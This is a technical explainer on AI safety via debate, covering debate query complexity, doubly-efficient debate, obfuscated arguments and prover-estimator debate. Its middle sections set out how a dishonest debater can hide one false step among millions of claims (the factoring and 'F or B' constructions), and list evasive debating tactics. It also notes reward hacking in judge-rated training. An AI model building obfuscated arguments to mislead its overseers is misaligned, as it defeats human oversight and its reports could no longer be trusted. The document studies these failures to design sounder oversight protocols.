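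The obstacle disappeared in November. On the 24th, OpenAI released a paper on matrix multiplication that also gives a lower bound for networks that test whether a list contains a repeated word. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) explains that any circuit converts into such a network with only linear growth in size, and that a researcher named Weis had already deduced a lower bound for circuits. For lists of 2^*w* words with 2*w* bits each, *N* bits in total, a circuit needs at least on the order of *N*(log *N*)^η gates, where η is a positive constant whose value the proof doesn't determine. For long enough lists, this exceeds any fixed multiple of *N*. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the conversion from circuits to networks.

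A proof that the judge needs log *N* + 6 bits for this list problem would therefore no longer improve on the best known circuit lower bound. But the new theorem doesn't provide such a proof. The transcript check shows only that a function with a small circuit has a debate in which the judge reads few bits. A function that needs a large circuit might also have such a debate, because the debaters can give the judge information that a circuit would have to compute.

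The remaining gap for the list problem is small. A circuit with on the order of *N* log *N* gates can sort the list and compare neighbouring words, so the DQC lies between log *N* and log *N* + log log *N* plus a constant. The barrier has moved but still exists. A lower bound of log *n* + log log *n* + 3 for a function in P would imply that the function needs circuits of at least *n* log *n* gates, and Zhou points out that the new theorem falls short of this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that DQC might offer a way to prove circuit bounds, since it counts only the bits the judge opens and ignores computation. The question matters much less for oversight, because with a million input bits the difference is between the judge reading 21 bits and 27.

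### Bits and human time

The title *Debate is efficient with your time* treats bits read as a measure of human effort. In the parity debate the judge reads 23 bits, about three characters of ordinary text, and 20 of them are an address. The judge also has to know which gate has that address and where its inputs come from. This is easy for parity, but another circuit might need a wiring diagram with a million entries, and DQC doesn't count the work of consulting it. DQC also leaves out the advice table in the PSPACE/poly theorem, which someone trustworthy would have to supply.

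This measure counts only the bits the judge reads, not the debaters' work. If the judge reads ℓ bits, dropping the unread rounds leaves at most about 2^ℓ rounds. That is some eight million rounds for 23 bits, which is manageable for software, but nine quintillion for 63. Many debates are much shorter. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, however, dropping rounds doesn't make winning moves any easier to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the counts change when the debaters have limited computing power or don't know the judge's program. They also ask whether debates between real language models would show the same logarithmic growth.

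DQC's most important omission is human judgment. Checking a gate means looking up one row in a four-row table, which a computer can do on its own. Deciding whether a study is flawed also produces one bit, but a person might need to spend an afternoon reading the whole study. DQC has no human-judgment oracle, so this bit counts the same as the output of an exclusive-or gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how questions that need human judgment affect the judge's total budget.

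## Honest debaters with polynomial resources: doubly-efficient debate

Debate query complexity leaves out the debaters' own work and the time people spend answering questions. Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023 and published at ICML in 2024, counts both. It also addresses the worry, raised by the prime-counting debate, that the honest debater might have the harder job.

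### The definition

A protocol specifies an honest Alice, an honest Bob and a judge, all with access to the same human-judgment oracle. Completeness and soundness must hold against every opponent, however long that opponent computes. For an input of length *n*, the protocol is doubly-efficient if:

- the honest debaters run in time polynomial in *n*;
- the judge's running time grows at most linearly with *n* and with *l*, the length of one question to the oracle;
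- the number of questions the judge puts to the oracle grows more slowly than *n*, and ideally doesn't grow at all.

The name "doubly-efficient" comes from research on delegated computation, in which a customer wants to check a result with much less computation than redoing the work would take. Kol and Raz give the example of a customer using two cloud companies, and *Refereed delegation of computation* describes protocols for several servers, at least one of them honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems for fixed human answers are close to classical results, but their treatment of random answers is newer.

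The definition offers a guarantee for computations that the honest debater can carry out. It doesn't make counting primes easier, so the protocol for the prime-counting game isn't doubly-efficient unless someone finds a polynomial-time way to count them.

Doubly-efficient debate also answers part of a common objection. Chen and colleagues argue that debate requires two equally able models, at least one of them truthful. The protocol does need a truthful debater that can run the computation under dispute, but the other debater can be far more powerful.

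### Fixed human answers

Suppose a program answers the question in *T* steps using *S* bits of memory, and any step may ask the human oracle a question. For now, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is a protocol in which the honest side always wins, the honest debaters run in time O(*T* log *T*), and the judge runs in time O(*S* log *T*) and asks the oracle O(1) questions, a fixed number that doesn't depend on *T*.

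The protocol is the halving game from the PSPACE theorem, in which Bob keeps picking a disputed half until one step is left. Each bound follows from a part of the game.

**The honest debaters run in O(*T* log *T*) time.** Honest Alice runs the program once and reads every midpoint off her record. Honest Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round. The stretch halves each time, so he runs at most *T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + ... steps, which is less than 2*T*. The log *T* factor arises because tracking a position in the program's memory takes about log *T* bits, so each step takes slightly longer to simulate.

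The judge does O(*S* log *T*) work, because the debate has about log *T* rounds and Alice writes down a complete memory state of *S* bits in each one. The judge reads all of these states and then checks the last step.

**Human questions, O(1).** A single step contains at most one question to the oracle, so the judge needs at most one human answer.

For a program that takes 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, and uses 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads around 30 states, or 300,000 bits. But if the program keeps a long document in memory, every state includes the document, and the judge has to read it about 30 times.

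The transcript check avoids this by letting the judge read only selected parts of what Alice wrote. An oracle question depends on up to *l* earlier bits, and each bit's address takes about log *T* bits, so the judge's time falls to O(*l* log *T*). The other two bounds stay the same.

### A contract with 10,000 clauses

Legal contracts are the paper's main motivating example. Suppose Alice has drafted a contract with 10,000 clauses of about 50 words each. The client will accept it if every clause does what they asked for and no two clauses conflict. Checking this takes 10,000 questions about single clauses and 49,995,000 about pairs, or roughly 50 million.

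1. Alice writes an entry for every question, containing the clause or clauses concerned and her prediction of what a person would say. She also keeps a running record of whether all the answers so far are favourable.
2. Bob works through the same 50 million questions. He finds that Alice has marked clauses 212 and 7,431 as compatible, although one allows 30 days for payment and the other charges interest after 14. He names that entry.
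3. A person reads the two clauses, about 100 words, and decides whether they conflict. If Bob had instead named a mistake in the running record, a computer could have checked it without asking anyone.

If the contract is sound and Bob makes up a conflict, the person reads the pair, sees no problem, and Alice wins. At a minute per question, a person would need more than 400 years of full-time work to check the whole contract. The debate takes one minute of human time, and a developer who trains on 1,000 such contracts needs at most 1,000 of these judgments. After training, the models still debate, but no person judges the debates, and users trust Alice's contract unless Bob points out a flaw.

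The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob predict human answers perfectly, because they have the same oracle as the judge. If Alice's predictions for the 50 million entries are 99.9999% accurate, about 50 are wrong, and a dishonest Bob who finds one of them can defeat a good contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the assumption may attribute too much power to the models. They leave open whether a protocol could work when the debaters have only an approximately correct copy of the oracle.

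### Random human answers

Two lawyers may disagree about the same clause, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the oracle answer at random, as if each query went to a person drawn from a large pool. Each question has a fixed probability of a yes, and every answer is an independent draw, though real disagreement may not work this way. The program's verdict is therefore also random, and the program must accept with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes and below 1/3 if it is no.

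To stop Alice from choosing the noise to suit herself, the debaters generate the randomness together. For each bit of the transcript:

1. Alice states the probability *p* that the bit is 1, given what comes before it.
2. A fresh copy of each debater picks a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's number. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.2.
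3. If the result is at most *p*, the bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can accept the step or challenge *p*. A challenge ends the debate, and the judge then puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to *p*.

If Bob never challenges, the last bit of the transcript decides the debate. As long as one debater picks a random number, the sum is also random, so the other cannot influence the bit. The copies are necessary because a debater who heard the other's number first could choose their own to produce any result.

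In the plan for reviewing research on caffeine and learning, Alice might exclude a study because she thinks 3/4 of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob challenges this figure, human raters examine the study. The judge compares their answers with her prediction, so Alice can win even if a quarter of the raters find no clear flaw.

### The smoothness condition

The judge sees only a sample of answers, so can't detect a very small error in *p*. Alice could therefore bias every probability slightly in her favour, and these errors could add up over *T* steps. To limit their combined effect, the theorem requires the program to be *K-Lipschitz*, which limits how much its verdict can change when the human answers change slightly.

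Write *M*^𝒪(*x*) for the verdict of program *M* on input *x* with oracle 𝒪. The program is *K*-Lipschitz at 𝒪 if, for every other oracle 𝒪′,

sup_*x* |P[*M*^𝒪(*x*) = 1] − P[*M*^𝒪′(*x*) = 1]| < *K* · sup_*z* |P[𝒪(*z*) = 1] − P[𝒪′(*z*) = 1]|.

Here "sup" means the largest value over all inputs *x* on the left and all questions *z* on the right. So if no question's chance of a yes answer changes by more than one percentage point, the program's chance of accepting changes by less than *K* percentage points.

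Under this condition, the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5. The table compares the costs with those for fixed answers.

| Human answers | Honest debaters' time | Judge's time | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, judge reads every message | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Fixed, judge reads selected parts | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Random, *K*-Lipschitz program | O(*K*²*T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

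The *K*² comes from sampling. If Alice can misstate each probability by up to 1/*d* without being caught, the verdict's probability can change by up to *K*/*d*, so *d* must grow in proportion to *K*. Estimating a probability to within 1/*d* takes on the order of *d*² answers, just as halving a poll's margin of error requires interviewing four times as many people.

The proof sets *d* to 150*K*, which limits the effect of undetected errors to 1/150. On a false claim, the program may wrongly accept with probability up to 1/3. The proof adds 1/150 for undetected errors, 1/25 for large lies that Bob misses or the judge's sample fails to expose, and 1/50 for mistaken challenges by Bob. The four terms add up to 2/5, the largest probability with which the judge may accept a false claim.

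Every program with *T* steps is *K*-Lipschitz for some *K* of order *T*, but once *K* reaches √*T*, the judge needs on the order of *T* human answers, about as many as it would take to run the whole program with people.

Suppose a program has access to 10,000 human answers. If it picks one at random and outputs it, its probability of outputting yes is the average of the answers' probabilities of being yes, and any *K* above 1 is enough. If it computes their parity, *K* has to be around 10,000. When the answers are otherwise certain, an error of one in 10,000 in each probability changes the parity about 43% of the time. Parity is among the hardest problems for the transcript check when the answers are random, though it was one of the easiest when the bits were fixed.

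Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this loses little, because asking for a statistic that one wrong answer can overturn is hardly meaningful. That is persuasive for opinion polls but not for contracts, which one bad clause is supposed to disqualify. The rule in the example therefore needs a *K* of about 50 million, and the theorem for random answers gives no savings in the paper's own motivating case.

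Asking several people and taking the majority answer can help, as Chen and colleagues suggest. If 90% of people would answer each question correctly, and the program asks 101 people each question, *K* = 10 is enough. This makes the program 101 times longer, but the debaters predict most of the answers, which takes no human time.

The constants are still enormous. With the values in the published proof, a challenge takes about 20 million human answers when *K* = 1 and about 2 billion when *K* = 10. Asking real people every question in the redundant program would take about 5 billion answers. A tighter proof could presumably give much smaller constants, but a developer can't judge from "O(*K*²)" alone whether the method is practical.

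We can handle this contract with less work if we define the oracle's answer as whatever most people would say. The answer is then fixed again, so we can use the transcript check, with the judge asking 101 people about the one entry that Bob challenges. If 90% of people agree, a panel of that size almost never gets the majority view wrong. The method fails when opinion is closely divided. If people split 51 to 49, the panel returns the minority view about 42% of the time, and a dishonest Bob can choose to challenge exactly those questions.

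### What the Lean proof covers

Irving (2023) announced the Lean proof of the theorem for random answers in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the theorem "fairly simple" and a good exercise for learning Lean 4.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* reports that its Lean code proves the protocol reaches the right verdict often enough. The code measures time only by counting each player's oracle queries, and it doesn't cover memory. It takes random bits from an outside source, so Lean hasn't checked how the debaters generate them together. The project also leaves out the theorems for oracles with fixed answers.

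The Lean theorem is slightly stronger than the published one in one respect, because it requires the program to be *K*-Lipschitz only on the input under debate. The constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean.

### When Alice supplies the solution

So far, the debaters have followed a program they were given. More often, a user wants an AI system to come up with its own solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover this case with versions of two standard complexity classes.

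NP^𝒪 is NP with an oracle, so the program checking a proposed solution *w* may also query human judgment. MA^𝒪 is the corresponding class when both the program and the oracle's answers can be random. The program must accept some *w* with probability above 2/3 if the right answer is yes, and must accept each *w* with probability below 1/3 if it is no.

Alice first writes *w*, and the debate is then about whether the checking program accepts it. This requires the same resources as before. For a contract, the input is the client's request and *w* is the draft, perhaps with an explanation of how it meets the request. In the caffeine example, Alice now proposes the plan instead of the researcher. She justifies each part of it, and the program checks the justification before carrying out the plan.

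The polynomial time limit applies only once Alice has *w*. Finding it might take exponentially long, as it can for SAT. So the theorem lets Alice defend a good contract in polynomial time but doesn't help her write one. Similarly, if Bob wins, the client learns that this draft is faulty but not that the request is impossible to meet.

The condition on false claims in MA^𝒪 is also demanding. If no acceptable contract exists, every possible draft must fail the check at least two-thirds of the time, including drafts carefully designed to mislead the raters. The theorem assumes this condition holds, so whoever designs the checking program has to ensure that it does.

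### Writing out the whole argument

These protocols save human effort but not debater effort. Alice has to produce the complete argument in steps that people can judge, and Bob has to be able to go through all of it. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a pull request, where Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism before Bob makes it. They call this "a significant sacrifice" compared with a debate that examines only the disputed part.

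Some conflicts in the contract appear only when one reads three clauses together, such as a definition, a deadline and a penalty. Checking all of the about 167 billion sets of three would multiply each debater's work by more than 3,000, but the person would still answer a single question.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (a post about the paper and later work on it) considers the objection that some AI reasoning can't be broken into human-checkable steps. It answers with the extended Church–Turing thesis, the conjecture that a standard model of a computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Since human judgment and AI reasoning are both computations, a human-checkable version of the AI's reasoning should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

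Even if the thesis is true, a polynomial increase in length can be far too large. If the length of the human-checkable version is the square of the original, an answer that takes Alice a million steps needs an argument of a trillion steps. The post gives the example of a model that has learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data. A full justification of the rule might be about as long as the data. The reply also doesn't guarantee that the longer version will be useful. A person could in principle check every multiplication inside a neural network, but that would only confirm that Alice ran the network correctly, not that the contract is sound.

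The theorems therefore cover only questions that a person could settle, given enough time, by reading a complete argument of polynomial length. This class is much smaller than PSPACE, and Li and colleagues describe it as more limited than the class that later protocols handle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether some intermediate model could give the honest debater an efficient strategy without requiring a complete transcript. The natural approach is recursive decomposition, in which Alice writes out only the parts that Bob disputes, but this lets her hide a false step where neither debater can find it.

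## Obfuscated arguments

Recursive decomposition saves work only if Bob can tell which part of Alice's argument to dispute. Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, splits each of those into ten more, and continues until there are six levels of subclaims. Of the million claims at the bottom, one is false. Bob can reach it with six challenges if he knows where it is, but if he has to guess, his chance of reaching it is one in a million.

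Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), reported that people debating physics questions could often build arguments in which the honest side had to guess. They called these *obfuscated arguments* and described them by four features:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong.
- A small number of false steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search is unlikely to turn up a false step.
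- Neither debater knows where the false steps are.

An honest Bob can only respond to such an argument by saying that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In either case, the judge sees a complicated argument and a disagreement about how likely it is to contain an error. Spot checks barely help, because almost every step of the obfuscated argument passes.

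Barnes and Christiano add the condition that an honest Alice can't convince the judge that Bob would have found an error if there were one. If she could, Bob's failure to name an error would count in her favour, and the judge could tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one.

### Debating physics questions

The experiments began at OpenAI in 2019. Two people who understood a question debated it before a judge who didn't, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

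Judgments of free-text debates were far from reliable, even when able and motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate. The first judges were online crowdworkers, who tended to rush. The team later screened for judges who answered five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly. Judges also had to get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would still be hard for them.

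Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. The researchers changed the rules to block each tactic as they noticed it.

| What dishonest debaters did | New rule |
|---|---|
| Evaded questions and steered away from weak points | Each side states a few short claims, the other side objects, and the next round covers one objection only |
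| Made true claims that together suggested a false conclusion | A debater can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a phrase after an attack | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Kept returning to the same question to stall | Choosing the next topic costs a few points |
| Overstated probabilities slightly | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

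The last rule addresses the way counting wins can reward overconfidence. If the honest probability is 98% and Alice says 99.99%, she looks better in 98 debates out of 100.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes said the team thought it had fixed the problems of ambiguity and of debates failing to focus on the right point, but she didn't expect any change of rules to fix obfuscated arguments. The fee for choosing a topic, for example, works only if the honest debater knows where the lie is. An honest debater who knows this can give up points several times, because the debate will end at a clear lie and the points will come back, while a dishonest debater never finds a lie and so doesn't recover them. Against an obfuscated argument, honest Bob gives up the points, guesses, and usually ends up disputing something true. Cross-examination fails similarly, because a copy of Alice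 doesn't know where the false step is either, so she has no need to contradict herself.

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that it must squirt equally far from both, ignoring friction, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. The pressure seemed higher in one pipe, and higher pressure should make water squirt further. The honest side was fairly confident that this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step was at fault.

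Barnes and Christiano then drew up argument trees for wrong answers to three questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the trees except to read every claim. Trees for right answers looked the same. One already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement about its bottom claims was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics.

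### Hiding a factor

Factoring gives a cleaner example. Alice claims that 8,051 is prime, although it equals 83 × 97.

Bob can show that Alice is wrong without finding either factor. If an odd number *p* is prime, 2^(*p*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. Dividing 2^8050 by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 isn't prime. The calculation takes about a dozen squarings. In practice people use the Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this test. Alice can run the test too, so both debaters know that her claim is false.

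A composite number always has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which for 8,051 is just under 90. Everyone can see that no number from 2 to 8 divides it, so the debate is about the 81 numbers from 9 to 89.

1. Alice says that there is no factor in 9–35, none in 36–62 and none in 63–89. Bob disputes the last interval.
2. Alice says that there is none in 63–71, 72–80 or 81–89. Bob again disputes the last.
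3. Alice says that there is none in 81–83, 84–86 or 87–89. Bob disputes 81–83.
4. Alice says that 81, 82 and 83 all fail to divide 8,051. Bob names 83, the judge does the division, and Bob wins.

Bob chose correctly because he had already found the factor 83, which takes at most 81 divisions. If he had guessed, he would have had a one in three chance of being right in each round, and a one in 81 chance of being right in every round. In general, if each round has *q* intervals and one of them contains the factor, random challenges succeed over *d* rounds with probability *q*^(−*d*).

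Suppose Alice makes the same claim about a 600-digit number that is the product of two random 300-digit primes. The primality test needs about 2,000 squarings, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. But there are about 10³⁰⁰ numbers to divide up. With ten intervals per round, the debate lasts 300 rounds, and Bob wins by guessing with probability 10⁻³⁰⁰. If he could search the last 10²⁰ numbers himself, his chance would still be 10⁻²⁸⁰. There are much faster ways to factor than trying every number, but as Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in July 2026, nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time, and RSA encryption depends on there being none. Alice only has to divide each interval into ten and say "no factor" every time.

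Holding more debates doesn't rescue Bob, since he would need around *q*^*d* of them to expect to catch her once.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular trick would defeat a real debate. Bob could present the primality test with a proof that it works, and the proof is short enough to check. They were worried about cases where the honest argument is also long. Alice can then reply that Bob's argument must contain a mistake that she can't find.

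The trick doesn't depend on numbers. Suppose Alice wants to support a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *B* that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and claims both "*F* or *B*" and "*F* or not *B*". Together they imply *F*. Because *F* is false, exactly one of the claims is false, and identifying it requires finding out whether *B* is true. She can split each claim again with a new statement *C*, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, all but one of them true. This is a tidied version of a recipe by Barnes and Christiano, who also give one for ordinary language. In that version, Alice looks for a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. It should probably be true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After enough rounds, she is either defending something true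 or has collected so many false assumptions that her answer follows easily from them.

The difficulty depends on the errors being rare. If 8 of the 1,024 claims are false, Bob's ten random challenges lead him to one less than 1% of the time, but if a quarter of the claims are false, he succeeds in one debate out of four. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless it contains many flaws. They had hoped that efficient debaters using shortcuts might get some of the benefit of the PSPACE and NEXP theorems. They now thought that polynomial-time debaters could be trusted only on problems in MA, where Alice can write out the whole argument for a randomized algorithm to check.

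### What is proved and what is disputed

Three different claims about obfuscation tend to get mixed up.

One mathematical result is that, if factoring is hard, recursive debate is unsound for polynomial-time debaters, at least when Bob can only dispute Alice's subclaims. To prove it, suppose that an efficient Bob could regularly beat an Alice who always says "no factor". Alice's strategy is so simple that one program could play both sides and read the factor off the final round, which would make it a fast factoring algorithm. The assumption that factoring is hard can't simply be dropped, because if P equals NP, factoring is easy and Bob can find the interval that contains a factor. Li and colleagues have proved, without any such conjecture, a limit that applies to every protocol that treats human judgment as a black box.

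Whether AI debaters will discover obfuscated arguments in training is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it. The physics arguments came from researchers who were trying to break the protocol. Barnes told AXRP that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that people can construct such arguments. They had written and reviewed a number of them, and judged that people could get good at it with practice. Barnes could sometimes sense that an approach was suspect in mechanics, but would have had no idea in quantum physics. Nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the same work as suggesting that obfuscation is "a likely attractor state in some settings", but a few puzzles are weak evidence for that claim.

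*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some encouraging evidence from training language models on mathematics tasks with a language model as judge. When a single model trained directly on the judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising while accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. But we can't tell from a gain in accuracy on problems with known answers whether debaters would obfuscate on long tasks where errors are much harder to locate.

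People also disagree about how many useful questions are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified by a small or robust argument, because experts often rely on concepts and instincts built up from experience. An AI system's learned rules of thumb raise the same difficulty, because neither debater is likely to retain a record of how well a rule did on each part of the training data. A system that learns efficiently discards such details.

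A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was more hopeful, arguing that Alice has to spread the chance of error thinly over many subclaims, which is easy with factors but may be recognizably hard on most subjects. The commenter suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test itself, to see what gets in the way. Someone replied that mild obfuscation is common, for instance when Alice offers the best answer she has found but suspects that a longer search would find a better one. Bob can often beat her in such cases by using more computing power. Factoring is unusual because it allows almost no partial progress. Both views are intuitions, and three physics puzzles are not enough to settle which is right.

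### A second oracle

The same post, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, models the problem using the human-judgment oracle *H* and a second oracle *D*, which represents whatever the AI systems can work out with their own shortcuts. Either oracle may answer yes, no or ⊥, meaning "I don't know". *D* can answer every question that *H* can, as well as some additional ones. For each additional question, a longer program can reach the same answer by querying only *H*.

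Suppose Alice's reasoning takes *t* steps, many of them questions to *D*, and each of these questions expands into *t* steps that a person could check. Written out in full, her argument has about *t*² steps. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this:

1. Alice writes out her *t* steps, including *D*'s answers.
2. Bob disputes one of those answers.
3. Alice writes out the *t* human-checkable steps behind it.
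4. Bob disputes one of these, and the judge checks it with at most one question to *H*.

If *t* is 1,000, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With five levels of oracles, she would write 5,000 instead of 10¹⁵.

An obfuscating Alice fills her argument with questions to which *D* answers ⊥. She writes down yes or no anyway, and exactly one of her answers is wrong. In the factoring example, each question would be whether a particular interval contains a factor. Bob can't use *D* to find out which answer to dispute, so he has to go through all *t* of them in detail, which brings the work back to *t*². Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem only by having Alice write everything out from the start.

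This formulation does identify a lie that Bob might be able to expose. Besides giving one wrong answer, Alice pretends to know things she doesn't.

### Testing Alice on a different question

Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed letting Bob test that pretence. In the factoring debate, Bob secretly picks two primes and multiplies them. He then asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy gets it wrong, he can continue the debate on this question and win. Otherwise, he has to dispute a step of the original argument.

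For this to work, Bob must be able to make up questions of the relevant type with a hidden solution, which the post calls a *trapdoor*. Alice must also be unable to tell these made-up questions from the ones that really come up in the debate.

Sometimes Bob can't make up such a question. A cryptographic hash function scrambles two strings, *x* and *w*, into an output that looks random. Suppose the subclaims are about whether, for a given *x*, some *w* produces an output of all zeros. Finding even one such pair is infeasible, so Bob has no solution to hide. If the target output can instead be any string, Bob can easily make up a question by picking *x* and *w* at random, computing the output and using it as the target.

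The post also considers the assumption that a question and its opposite are about equally likely to come up. Bob could then choose a candidate solution first and ask whichever version it satisfies. But the opposite of an easy question may be very hard. For example, computers can quickly decide whether there is a route between two points of at most a certain length. Deciding whether there is a longer route that visits no point twice is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The assumption would therefore require debaters to solve intractable problems.

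A more basic objection is that the copy of Alice can say "I don't know". It might notice that it has no factors for Bob's number, while Alice might know the factors of the original one. The copy's ignorance counts against Alice only if the two questions are about equally hard for her. Brown-Cohen and Irving agreed that they needed an assumption of this sort and said they didn't know how to formalize it usefully. An honest Alice can lose by failing a harder question than her own if the definition of "similar" questions is too loose, but Bob may have no question to ask if it is too strict.

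### What a solution would have to prove

A solution would be a theorem about a stated family of questions that split into *q* subclaims at each of *d* levels. It would have to provide a protocol with three properties.

1. *Completeness*: if the claim is true and Alice can answer all the subclaims she uses, she wins against every Bob, including one who keeps insisting that there is an error he can't locate.
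2. *Soundness*: if the claim is false, then for every Alice there is a Bob who wins using only moderately more computation than she does, even if neither can find the false subclaim.
3. *Cost*: nobody has to write out all *q*^*d* claims, the judge asks people only a few questions, and the honest side's advantage is big enough to show up in far fewer than *q*^*d* debates.

It is easy to design a protocol with any two of completeness, soundness and efficiency. If Alice wins unless Bob points to a false step, the protocol is complete and efficient but not sound, because she can win with an obfuscated argument whose false step Bob can't find. If Alice loses whenever Bob insists that there is an error, the protocol is sound but not complete, because Bob can block true claims as well as false ones. Writing out the entire argument makes the protocol complete and sound but inefficient.

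An honest Alice and an obfuscating Alice look alike to the judge, but only the honest one can answer her own subclaims. A successful protocol has to make that difference affect the score. Prover-estimator debate does so by asking Bob to assign probabilities to the subclaims instead of locating the error. However, Alice can then lose with a true claim if her argument for it is too fragile.

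## Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator, Bob, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the prover, Alice, decides which of his estimates to dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the protocol in June 2025. A group of six, including Brown-Cohen, corrected its main theorem in July 2026.

The idea resembles code review, where it's hard to find the bug in a large program, but a reviewer can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests of those parts. In the pull-request debate, Alice would have to supply enough tests that her code probably works even if Bob has doubts about each test. If the code fails and neither of them can locate the bug, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

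### The rules

The debaters start with a question and a simple program, the *rule*, which computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The rule might be that a claim is true if all its subclaims are. The debate has *d* rounds of splitting claims into subclaims, followed by one human judgment.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states the probability *p* that the correct answer is yes.
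2. Alice says whether *p* is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the subclaims. It assigns a probability to each of the 2^*q* combinations of true and false, so it also shows which subclaims he expects to fail together.
4. A random source that both sides trust draws one combination from Bob's distribution, and the judge applies the rule to it.
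5. Alice picks one subclaim. The probability that Bob's distribution gives it becomes the new *p*, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After *d* splits, Alice says in which direction the last *p* is wrong, and a person judges the last claim.

In step 6, a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the last claim, so Alice can't invent evidence to fit the debate. A person answers only one question per debate.

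Alice collects rewards during the debate. Let *a* be 1 if she says *p* is too low, −1 if she says it is too high, and 0 if she accepts it. The number ρ ≥ 1 is set in advance and determines how fragile her arguments may be.

| Stage | Alice's reward |
|---|---|
| Start | 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if a random bit that is 1 with probability *p* matches her answer, otherwise 0 |
| Split with *k* levels left (*k* runs from *d* down to 1) | *a*(*v* − *p*)/ρ^*k*, where *v* is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if not |
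| Human judgment | *a*(*h* − *p*), where *h* is the person's answer, 1 or 0 |

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total payoff. The protocol has no declared winner, so completeness and soundness are instead statements about Alice's expected payoff.

The reward for a split depends on whether Bob's estimates are consistent. Suppose he first gave a claim a 40% chance of being true. If his new distribution also makes it true 40% of the time, Alice's expected reward is zero whichever direction she named. If the new distribution makes it true 70% of the time and she had said 40% was too low, her expected reward is 0.3/ρ^*k*.

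### One falsehood among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which, although both know that the claim itself is false, as they do after a primality test in the factoring debate.

Bob sets *p* = 0. In his joint distribution, exactly one subclaim is false, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a 90% chance of being true, while the claim has no chance. Bob is consistent, so Alice earns nothing for the split, and she gets no starting reward either. She then has to pick a subclaim for the human judgment. If she says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine debates out of ten and loses 0.9 in the other. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed. Her expected payoff is zero either way.

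Bob needs the joint distribution for this. If he could give only a separate probability of 90% for each of the ten subclaims, and the protocol treated them as independent, all ten would come out true about 35% of the time. That would contradict his *p* = 0, and Alice could collect a reward for it.

Now suppose that the claim is true, all ten subclaims hold, and Alice is honest. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates. Alice again earns nothing at the start or for the split, and she gains 0.1 at the end by correctly saying that 90% is too low. So the honest Alice earns 0.1 in every debate, and the dishonest one earns the same in nine debates out of ten.

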